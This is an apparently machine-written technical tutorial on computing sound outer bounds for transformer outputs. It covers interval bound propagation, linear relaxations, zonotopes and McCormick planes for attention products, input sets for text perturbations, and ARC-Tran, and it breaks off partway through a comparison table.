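# Computing sound outer bounds on what a transformer can output

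## Reachable sets, bound propagation and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into numbers, usually scores for which token should come next. Engineers mostly learn how such a network behaves by running it on examples. Neural network verification, a field between machine learning and the older study of program correctness, aims at a mathematical proof that the network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever run. The central object in such a proof is the reachable set. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, define it for a network f and an input set X as

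f(X) = { f(x) : x in X },

which is simply every output the network can produce when the input ranges over X. The same definition works for a single layer, with the layer's own inputs and outputs.

If we could compute f(X), we could verify the network by checking whether f(X) contains a bad output. For networks of useful size, f(X) takes far too long to compute, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of f(X) and possibly more. If this set contains no bad output, neither does f(X). A method is sound if it never leaves out a value the network can reach, and complete if it finds a proof whenever the property is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important properties for classifying verifiers where safety is at stake. Exact methods are both sound and complete, but nearly all methods that work on transformers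 are only sound.

Giving up completeness has a price. An over-approximation may contain a bad output that no input actually produces, and then the proof fails although the network is fine. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, puts the consequence plainly: when an approximate method fails, we do not know whether the property holds. A failed proof is not a counterexample. (A counterexample is a concrete input, and anyone can check it by running the network.)

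The opposite mistake is to treat a failed attack as a proof that no attack can succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small image classifier and a picture of a handwritten eight. The classifier still labelled the picture an eight after the worst alteration found by a strong gradient-based attack, which used 200 steps and 10 random restarts. Exhaustive search then found an equally small alteration that made the classifier label it a two. The reachable set includes every output that attacks find, but it can also include outputs they miss, which an over-approximation is guaranteed to contain.

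A sound bound can also be too wide to prove anything of interest, in which case it is usually called vacuous. An example is the bound that every next-token probability lies between 0 and 1, which holds for every language model. Sharifi and Fazlyab note that incomplete methods tend to produce vacuous bounds when the network is deep or the input set is large. Much of the work on transformers aims to avoid such bounds.

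### What an exact answer costs

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the difficulty. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. It is the first part of a worked example from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it returns zero), so there are four cases. If both are active, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between 0 and 2. If only the first is active, the output is x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is active, it is x₁ − x₂. Both are at most 2. If neither is active, the output is 0. The exact range is therefore [0, 2].

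Two ReLUs took four cases. A network with n of them can take 2ⁿ, and no known method always avoids this exponential growth. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether some allowed input leads a ReLU network to an output of a given kind is NP-complete. The proof uses ReLUs to represent logical conditions. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single unit acts as an "or". The sum of n such units is n exactly when all n conditions hold. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach n would also quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying many such conditions at once.

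The theoretical results are more discouraging for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders that read a whole sequence and either accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one input. No algorithm can do this for every encoder in a class that uses an idealised form of attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens, and allows inputs of any length. This result does not apply to real models with a fixed context window. Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written down. Fixed-width arithmetic, which real hardware uses, also makes the problem decidable in principle, but it remains intractable in general. These results do not rule out incomplete methods.

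Exact methods can do better in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Albarghouthi reports that by 2021 exact methods could handle networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs. But *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes exact methods as unable to process transformers the size of BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards.

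### Three ways to push a set through a network

Bound propagation computes an outer bound on the reachable set instead of the exact set. It starts from a simple description of the input set and updates it one operation at a time, enlarging the set wherever the format cannot represent the exact result. If every step is sound, the final bound is sound too. Three formats are most common, and their results differ on the small network above.

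The crudest outer bounds are intervals, which give each coordinate a separate lower and upper bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these intervals layer by layer. For an affine layer, which multiplies by a fixed matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, Gowal and colleagues represent each interval by its midpoint μ and radius r. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For an activation function that never decreases, IBP applies the function to both endpoints. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

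In the example, x₁ + x₂ has midpoint 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies in [−2, 2], and so does x₁ − x₂. After ReLU, each lies in [0, 2], so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by [0, 4], which is twice as wide as the true range. To reach 4, both ReLUs would have to return 2 at once, which needs x₂ = 1 for the first and x₂ = −1 for the second. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x₂.

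Linear bounds keep that link. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, works in much the same way. The first step is a relaxation, which replaces a nonlinear operation with simpler bounds that enclose it. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero, so the bounds are exact in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) lies on or above the function everywhere on [l, u], and any line λz with slope λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. DeepPoly uses whichever of λ = 0 and λ = 1 leaves less area between the upper and lower lines.

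Then the method works backward from the output. To bound an expression from above, it replaces every activation with a positive coefficient by its upper line and every activation with a negative coefficient by its lower line, then does the same one layer earlier, until only the inputs remain. In the example both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1, and

f ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

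The x₂ terms cancel because we substitute back to the inputs before plugging in any numbers. The two areas are equal here, so we can choose λ = 0. The lower bound is then 0, and the result is [0, 3].

The last step, finding the largest value of a linear function over the input set, has a closed form for the usual sets. For all inputs within distance ε of a centre x₀, the maximum of Λx + c is Λx₀ + c plus ε times a norm of Λ (for a box, the sum of the absolute values of its entries). This makes these methods fast. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex could take hours to find the exact smallest harmful perturbation for a network with 300. But relaxing each activation first requires its own l and u, so the backward pass has to be repeated for every layer in turn.

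Each ReLU gets only one lower line, although both 0 and z are valid, because keeping both would make the computation exponential again. Singh and colleagues point out that a sum over p such units would then have 2ᵖ candidate lower bounds.

The third format is the zonotope, a centre plus a sum of generator vectors, each scaled by a variable εᵢ between −1 and 1. Coordinates can share the same εᵢ, which lets the format record dependence between them. Affine maps are exact on zonotopes. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so the two ReLU inputs are exactly ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂.

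ReLU is not. The rule in Albarghouthi's textbook wraps the ReLU graph in a parallelogram with slope λ = u/(u − l), and adds one new generator for the parallelogram's height. Here λ = 0.5, and the centre shift and the new generator's size both come to u(1 − λ)/2 = 0.5. The two units become

0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ and 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄,

and their sum is 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄. The ε₂ terms cancel, just as the x₂ terms did before. The range is [−1, 3].

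The zonotope therefore gives a tighter upper bound than the interval but a looser lower bound, because the parallelogram extends below zero and ReLU's output is never negative. Both sets are sound, so their intersection [0, 3] is sound too, and combining formats in this way adds little computation. Zonotopes also need only a forward pass, which makes them attractive for large networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) brought this kind of analysis to convolutional image networks and to smooth activations such as tanh with its DeepZ verifier. However, every ReLU whose input range straddles zero adds a generator, so in practice one has to merge or drop generators to keep the computation manageable.

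The output never exceeds 2.5, but none of the three methods can prove it. Cutting the input set in half tightens the linear bound. On x₁ ≥ 0 the upper lines become steeper and the bound drops to 8/3, and on x₁ ≤ 0 it drops to 4/3, so the overall bound falls from 3 to 8/3, or about 2.67. More cuts would prove the 2.5 bound, but they require more runs, and in the limit this takes as much computation as finding the exact answer.

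### The dependency problem

The slack in the interval result comes from a general property of interval arithmetic, which treats each occurrence of a quantity as if it could vary independently of the others. For example, if x is in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This is called the dependency problem, and it matters more for transformers than for any earlier architecture.

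Ignoring the dependence between outputs can prevent a proof even when the bounds on each output are decent. The full example of Singh and colleagues has a second layer and two outputs, o₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 1 and o₂ = h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are hidden units. Their analysis puts o₁ in [1, 5.5] and o₂ in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives a worst case of 1 − 2 = −1 for o₁ − o₂, which does not prove that o₁ is always larger. But h₂ cancels in the difference, leaving o₁ − o₂ = h₁ + 1. Back-substitution on this expression gives [1, 4], so o₁ is always larger. Verifiers therefore directly bound the margin, the difference between the desired output and the largest other output, instead of bounding each output separately.

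Both of these cases involve only sums and differences, where linear bounds and zonotopes fix the problem. Products are harder. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1]. Interval multiplication takes the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products, so it puts x · x in [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1] because a square is never negative. A zonotope doesn't fix this by itself. If x = ε₁, the product is ε₁², which is not a centre plus scaled generators, so the verifier has to relax it.

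A special rule for squares would usually not apply in attention, where the two factors are usually different functions of the same input. For example, the two sums from the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each lie in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic puts their product in [−4, 4]. The product equals x₁² − x₂², which stays in [−1, 1]. The bound is therefore four times too wide after a single multiplication, and a transformer performs a great many multiplications.

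### Inside one transformer block

A language model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, called the token's embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. A stack of blocks then updates the vector at each position, which is called the residual stream. The blocks share a design but have different trained weights. Each block contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately.

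Attention starts with three matrix multiplications. From the vector xᵢ at position i the block computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Roughly, the query describes what position i is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value what it passes on if another position attends to it. For each pair of positions the block then computes a score,

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights:

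aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the result for position i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In models that generate text, j runs only over position i and the ones before it, so no token can draw on later ones. A block does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and a further matrix mixes the heads' results.

The block then adds the attention result to xᵢ, a step called residual addition. Normalisation rescales the resulting vector, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, then applying a fixed scale and shift. Many newer models normalise before attention instead of after it, and some skip the subtraction. The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. The block adds this result to the residual stream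 too, usually with another normalisation nearby.

After the last block, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system either picks the most probable token or samples one from these probabilities. It then appends the chosen token to the input and runs the computation again, so any uncertainty about the choice affects every later step.

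### Which operations the basic tools cover

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for verifying transformers. It sorts their operations into linear transformations, nonlinear functions of one variable, and the operations in self-attention. The first two kinds also appear in feed-forward networks. In the paper's analysis, self-attention adds multiplication and division where both quantities are uncertain. The table below applies this distinction to the whole transformer block.

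| Step | Operation | Basic tools |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values, mixing of heads, logits | Affine map | Linear bounds and zonotopes add no error; intervals drop dependence |
| Residual addition | Sum of two vectors | Same as for affine maps |
| Activation in the feed-forward layer | Function of one variable | Standard relaxations |
| Scores | Sum of products, query times key | Not covered |
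| Softmax | Exponential, then a quotient | Exponential covered, quotient not |
| Weighted sum | Sum of products, attention weight times value | Not covered |
| Normalisation | Entry divided by a standard deviation | Not covered |
| Choice of the most probable token | Comparison of logits | Covered through the margin |

The endpoint rule for activations is sound only if the function never decreases. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, dips to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 before it rises. On [−2, 0] the endpoints give roughly [−0.05, 0], which leaves out values the unit can take, so a verifier has to include the minimum separately. Some models also use a gated feed-forward layer, which multiplies two branches entry by entry. This introduces products of two uncertain values, which an ungated feed-forward layer doesn't have.

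Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on softmax. Take two tokens whose scores both lie in [−1, 1]. Each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing one interval by the other puts the first attention weight between 0.07 and 3.69, though no attention weight can exceed 1. This is the dependency problem again, because the numerator also appears in the denominator. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) leaves one occurrence of each score, and the same intervals then give the true range, 0.12 to 0.88. The calculation is harder with hundreds of tokens and a later multiplication by uncertain values, and relaxations designed for softmax are meant to recover the precision lost in plain division. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) develops one such relaxation.

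The products are the larger burden because there are so many of them. A single head in one block, with 128 tokens and vectors of length 64, computes 128 × 128 scores, each a sum of 64 products. That makes just over a million multiplications of two uncertain numbers, and the weighted sums need about a million more (half as many in each case if tokens attend only backward). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) mainly targets the dot product because it occurs throughout attention and its relaxation strongly affects what a verifier can prove.

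Attention also makes each position depend on all the positions it attends to, which Shi and colleagues call cross-position dependency. In a feed-forward layer that works on each position alone, the bounds for one position involve only that position. But when a backward pass from a single output reaches its first attention layer, it spreads to the whole sequence, and the verifier has to store and multiply coefficients for all of those positions.

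## Choosing the set of inputs and the property to prove

Besides the network, a verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, write the task as

for every z in X_in, f(z) is in X_out.

A proof covers only the inputs in X_in, so a correct proof over a badly chosen set can be worthless. The choice is fairly easy for images, because changing every pixel slightly gives another image, but text has no such obvious neighbourhood. A model can be robust under one distance between texts and fragile under another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses three: the Hamming distance, which counts replaced tokens, the Levenshtein distance, which also counts insertions and deletions, and a semantic distance.

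### Balls around embeddings

Many transformer verifiers work with embeddings instead of text. Shi and colleagues pick some positions in a sentence, let the embedding at each one vary by up to ε, and hold the others fixed. This set of inputs suits bound propagation well, but a vocabulary is finite, so no text produces nearly all of the embeddings in the set.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They defined the distance between two embeddings as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. Their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are therefore 3 to 7% of the smallest distance and 1 to 2% of the median nearest-neighbour distance.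 They use radii of about the same size for their certificates on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, but they compared the radii with token distances only in BERT-tiny.

A ball of that size around a BERT-tiny token contains no other token, so the only real sentence in the set is the original, and one ordinary run of the network would be enough to check the property for it. The proof adds information only about input vectors that don't correspond to text, which someone who can only type cannot produce. Zhang, Huang and colleagues have in mind attackers who use gradients to alter the vectors directly, and prompt tuning, which trains input vectors instead of choosing words.

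Larger balls contain other texts, but these may not have the intended meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. They embed each sentence as a single vector and find that small balls around these vectors are easy to verify but contain few other sentences, while larger balls contain more and are harder to verify.

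Sentences with nearby vectors can also differ in meaning. In one of their examples, a chatbot has to recognise when a user asks whether it is human. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences fall in one verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets the second one wrong.

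### Synonyms and boxes

A more direct approach is to list the allowed replacements for each word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) draws them from the word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. It excludes neighbours beyond a distance limit and replacements that make the text much less likely under a language model. Because every word can change independently, the film reviews in its IMDB dataset have a median of 10³¹ variants each. *S-GBT* (2026) still uses this kind of set, built from nearest neighbours within a distance limit.

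Running all 10³¹ variants is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues compute the smallest box that contains the embeddings of each word's synonyms. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among the synonyms to the largest. The box contains the embedding of every allowed word, so the proof is sound, but it also contains many points that are not embeddings of allowed words. If two tokens differ in all 768 coordinates of their GPT-2 embeddings, their box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of those corners are the tokens' embeddings.

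The extra points can make a proof fail. Suppose two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the network's margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. The margin is 0.5 for both words. But the box also contains (0, 1), where the margin is −0.5, so the proof fails because of a vector that is not a word. This is the dependency problem again, arising before the first layer. Using the line segment between the two embeddings would avoid the failure, because the margin is 0.5 everywhere on it. Jia and colleagues keep the box but first transform the word vectors with a small trained layer, which tends to make the synonyms fill more of the box.

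A separate box for each word also allows every word to change at once, even if the intended set allows at most δ changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use a tighter shape. For every sentence p that differs from the original x₀ in one symbol, they take the point

x₀ + δ(p − x₀),

and then use the convex hull of these points and x₀, meaning all their weighted averages. A sentence with δ replaced words is the plain average of the δ matching points, so the hull contains it. One of their examples is the sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", which has 2,951 variants with up to three typos from neighbouring keys. The hull needs only one corner for each single typo, plus the original. Its weakness is that each corner moves one symbol δ times as far as a real replacement would, so the hull gets looser as δ grows.

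Linear bounds can avoid the box at the input altogether. After the backward pass, the lower bound is a constant plus one term Wᵢe(wᵢ) for each word, where e(wᵢ) is the word's embedding. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) minimises this sum over the actual synonyms. Let gᵢ,ⱼ be the lowest value after i words, j of them replaced, and let S(wᵢ) be the allowed replacements for word i. Then

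gᵢ,ⱼ = min( gᵢ₋₁,ⱼ + Wᵢe(wᵢ), gᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁ + min over w in S(wᵢ) of Wᵢe(w) ).

Word i can be kept or replaced. If the best replacements for three words would lower the bound by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a budget of two replacements lowers it by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. This step minimizes the linear function exactly, but the relaxations inside the network still loosen the bound.

### Paraphrases

Running the model on each paraphrase in a finite list gives an exact answer for that list, so reachability analysis isn't needed. A verifier becomes useful when the set should also cover rewordings that nobody wrote down.

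Casadio and colleagues embed a sentence and several variants of it, then enclose the embeddings in a box, which they rotate to fit them more closely. They use a box because the exact convex hull takes too much computation in high dimensions. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and captured more unseen rewordings. Their better size and shape both contributed to the improvement.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues build a zonotope from five paraphrases instead. If x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽⁵⁾ are the embeddings at one position and x̄ is their mean, the set is

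x̄ + Σᵢ αᵢ(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̄), with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

Every weighted average of the paraphrases has this form, with the weights as the αᵢ, so the set contains their convex hull. Because the αᵢ can be negative, it also contains points on the far side of the mean. The spread is up to 3,500 times that of the calibrated ball, and this changed what the analysis could detect. The two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer looked equally stable with the small ball, but with the paraphrase sets, one head provably kept its most-attended token in 43 to 57% of cases and the other in 0 to 57%, depending on the set.

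The five paraphrases need to have the same length, because the construction compares them position by position. Most real rewordings add or remove words.

### Edits that change the length

An edit-distance ball, which contains every text within r edits of the original, can allow such changes. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines this ball for any combination of deletions, insertions and substitutions. If only deletions are allowed, the distance is not symmetric, because a deletion can turn "the movie" into "movie" but not "movie" into "the movie". *AdaptDel* certifies these balls by randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly shortened copies of the text and takes a vote. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, whereas bound propagation gives a deterministic guarantee about the network itself.

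An edit-distance ball treats all edits alike, including those that reverse the meaning. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduced a language for specifying which edits are allowed. Each edit has a match rule that determines where it applies, a replace rule that lists the possible results, and a limit on how often it can occur. For example, one edit could delete "to" or "the", and another could change "movie" to "film" or "movies". If each can occur at most once, "to the movie" has nine variants, including the original.

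*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021) introduces ARC, a method that proves robustness to such edits for LSTMs, older networks that read one token at a time and carry a state of fixed size. ARC fills in a table of states. Entry (i, j) covers edited texts that have i tokens so far and have used up the first j tokens of the original, with a separate entry for each combination of edits made. The network reaches an entry either from (i − 1, j − 1), by reading original token j unchanged, or from (i − t, j − s), when an edit replaces s original tokens with t new ones.

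When several texts reach the same entry, ARC joins their states into one interval. Joining [1, 2] with [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes values such as 5 that neither interval contained. But joining keeps the number of LSTM steps linear in the length of the text, for a fixed set of edits and limits.

### ARC-Tran: attention as a recurrence

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, extended this approach to transformers with a method called ARC-Tran. ("Decoder-only" means that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and an RNN, or recurrent neural network, is the family to which LSTMs belong.)

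Position encodings need care. A transformer of this kind adds a position vector pᵢ to the embedding tᵢ of token i. If an edit deletes "to" from "to the", the word "the" moves to the first position, so its input should be t₂ + p₁. A verifier that adds the positions before making the edits would use t₂ + p₂, and its bounds could leave out the true value. ARC-Tran keeps the two parts separate and uses

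eᵢ,ⱼ = tⱼ + pᵢ

for original token j at new position i. ARC's table already tracks both numbers.

Attention is harder because the last position depends on all earlier keys and values. Storing an interval for each of them takes more memory and does not record how many edits have occurred. For example, suppose the text is "A B", the synonyms of its two words are "a" and "b", and only one substitution is allowed. The variants with one substitution are "a B" and "A b", but separate intervals for the two positions also include "a b", which has two substitutions.

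ARC-Tran avoids this by computing attention one token at a time. Fix the query of the last position, let sᵢ be its score with token i, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Start with g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁, then repeat

gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ)),
fᵢ = vᵢσ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) + fᵢ₋₁σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ).

By induction, exp(gᵢ) is the sum of the exponentials of the first i scores. So σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) is the softmax weight of token i among the first i tokens, and the other σ is the total weight of the earlier ones. Each step therefore mixes the new value into a running weighted average, and after the last token f equals the ordinary attention result. For example, with three equal scores of 0 and the values 1, 3 and 5, the running average is 1, then 2, then 3. The two recurrent layers are g and f, and g feeds into f.

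The two σ factors always sum to one, but plain interval arithmetic would not use this fact. ARC-Tran therefore rewrites fᵢ in two forms that each contain only one σ, bounds both forms, and intersects the results.

The equivalence is stated for one layer because a token's key and value in that layer depend only on the token and its position, so the recurrence can compute them as it processes the input. In a second layer, the key at position i depends on the first layer's output at position i, which is an average over all earlier tokens, computed with that position's query. The running average for the last position doesn't contain this information. Models that do carry a fixed-size state allow much larger sets. Xie and Alanwar (2026) certify state-space models, an alternative to transformers, for any number of repetitions of a perturbed passage before the document, as described in *Interval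 Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested ARC-Tran on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Their model had one layer with two attention heads and no layer normalisation. They allowed up to two word duplications, which lengthen the text, and up to two synonym substitutions. Certified accuracy is the share of test sentences for which ARC-Tran proves that the model classifies the sentence correctly under all allowed edits. Exhaustive accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly under all of them, found by running every variant.

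| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% |
| Random edited examples | 80.51% | 8.95% | 67.33% |
| Examples from HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack | 79.79% | 14.22% | 71.22% |
| Training on ARC-Tran's bounds | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% |

The normally trained model was robust on 63% of the sentences, but ARC-Tran's bounds were too loose to prove this for more than 9%. Training on the bounds reduced the gap between actual and provable robustness from 54 points to 8. The resulting model was only slightly more robust than one trained with HotFlip, so the main effect was to make its robustness provable. The experiment didn't include deletions, although the method allows them. The recurrence is slower than ordinary attention on graphics processors because it must process the tokens in order.

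### The property as a margin

All these proofs aim at the same kind of conclusion. A classifier computes a logit f_k(x) for each class k and picks the largest. To prove that it picks class y for every input in X, write the margin as

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

and show that its minimum over X is positive. A positive lower bound on the minimum is enough. The maximum inside the formula is not linear, but verifiers can bound f_y − f_k separately for each rival k. Xie and Alanwar use a simpler test on separate logit intervals, where the lower end for y must exceed the upper end for every rival. Like the subtraction of separate output intervals in the earlier two-output example, this test can fail although the margin is positive.

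A positive margin proves that the answer stays the same, but it proves that the answer is right only if y is right.

For a language model, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and "the most probable next token stays fixed" fits the formula. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the proof needs 50,256 logit differences. "The model never ranks token k first" also fits, and can be easier to prove because it is enough to find one other token whose logit always exceeds that of k, even if that token never ranks first either.

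Proving properties of sampled text requires more than a positive margin. A margin of m means that the top token is at least exp(m) times as probable as any single rival, but the rivals together can still be more probable than the top token. If GPT-2's margin is 5, all 50,256 rivals could have logits 5 below the top token's, and the top token's probability would then be only 0.3%. The margin alone guarantees the top token a probability of one half only if it is at least about 10.8.

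The property "the answer is harmless" doesn't fit this form. The network produces an answer over many runs, each with a different input, so no single vector of logits determines it. Harmlessness also has no formula in terms of logits. A second network could classify the answers, but the proof would then be about that network's classifications, including its mistakes. Requiring every token of the answer to stay the same is also a poor substitute, because it would rule out harmless changes of wording and would certify a harmful answer that never changes. Properties of whole responses therefore usually call for bounds on probability. The chatbot that must recognise questions about whether it is human is an easier case, because a classifier can make that decision before the model writes anything, and a margin can describe the decision.

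## Bounding the products inside attention

Attention multiplies two uncertain numbers in two places. The scores multiply a query coordinate by a key coordinate, and the weighted sum multiplies an attention weight by a value coordinate.

A relaxation built for an activation function cannot handle a product such as qk, because it allows only one uncertain input. If k were fixed at 3, the product would be 3q, which is linear in q. When both factors are uncertain, the slope in q is k, which is unknown. The graph of qk is a saddle, which curves upward along q = k and downward along q = −k. The exponential curves upward everywhere, so any tangent line lies below it and gives a valid lower bound, but a tangent plane to a saddle cuts through the surface. At q = 2 and k = 0, for example, the tangent plane is 2k, and the error qk − 2k = (q − 2)k is positive at some nearby points and negative at others.

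Earlier verifiers for recurrent networks used gradient descent to find planes that bound similar products. Shi and colleagues considered this too slow for transformers, where a single head can need millions of planes, so they derived a formula that takes constant time per product.

### Four planes over a rectangle

Suppose earlier bounds put x in [a, A] and y in [b, B]. Then x − a, A − x, y − b and B − y are never negative, and neither is the product of any two of them. Expanding four such products gives

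(x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ bx + ay − ab,
(A − x)(B − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ Bx + Ay − AB,
(x − a)(B − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ Bx + ay − aB,
(A − x)(y − b) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ bx + Ay − Ab.

Each right-hand side is a plane, and in optimisation these are called the McCormick bounds. Shi and colleagues chose bx + ay − ab as the lower plane and Bx + ay − aB as the upper one. Both touch the surface along the whole edge x = a, so they are tight when x is near a and loosen as x increases.

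The gap between xy and the plane bx + ay − ab is exactly (x − a)(y − b), which is zero along the edges x = a and y = b and largest at the corner (A, B). If r and s are the half-widths of the two intervals, the gap averages rs over the rectangle and reaches 4rs at that corner.

No lower plane has a smaller average gap than the two given earlier. A plane's average height over a rectangle is the average of its heights at two opposite corners. At the corners (a, B) and (A, b), a lower plane can be no higher than aB and Ab respectively, so its average height is at most (aB + Ab)/2. This maximum is rs below the average of xy, and both of the earlier lower planes reach it. Shi and colleagues give a longer proof of this optimality and note in an appendix that the second pair of planes is equally good.

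Take q in [1, 3] and k in [−1, 1]. The lower planes are

P₁ = −q + k + 1 and P₂ = q + 3k − 3.

At the midpoint (2, 0), both planes give −1, while the true product is 0. At (1, −1), P₁ gives the exact product, −1, while P₂ gives −5. At (3, 1), P₂ gives the exact product, 3, while P₁ gives −1. The planes cross along the line q + k = 2. P₁ is higher where q + k < 2 and P₂ is higher where q + k > 2, so neither is best everywhere.

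The average gap is the product of two half-widths, so it grows quickly as the intervals widen. Suppose the query and key vectors have 64 coordinates, each with a half-width of 0.1. The bound on each product is then off by 0.01 on average. The score is the sum of these products divided by √64 = 8, so its bound is off by 64 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.08 on average. With half-widths of 0.5, this error is 2. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of 2 becomes a factor of 7.4. Planes therefore work well for small input sets in the first layer, but they get worse quickly once earlier layers have widened the intervals.

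The same planes bound the product of an attention weight and a value. In the earlier two-token example, the weight lay between 0.12 and 0.88, a half-width of 0.38. If the value coordinate lies in [−1, 1], the bound on each product is loose by 0.38 on average. Bounding the products one at a time also ignores the constraint that the weights sum to one, which some softmax relaxations use.

### The best plane depends on the rest of the network

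The rectangle allows q and k to vary independently, but both come from the same input. Let t be an input between −1 and 1, with q = 2 + t and k = t. The intervals for q and k are the same as before, but (q, k) now moves only along the diagonal from (1, −1) to (3, 1). The product is t² + 2t. Substituting q and k into the planes gives P₁ = −1 for every t, and P₂ = 4t − 1.

A margin is rarely just one product. Other parts of the network add terms that also depend on t, and these terms determine which plane gives the better bound. The table gives lower bounds on three expressions. Its last column uses the best weighted average of P₁ and P₂.

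| Expression | True minimum | Intervals | P₁ | P₂ | Best mix of P₁ and P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qk | −1 | −3 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
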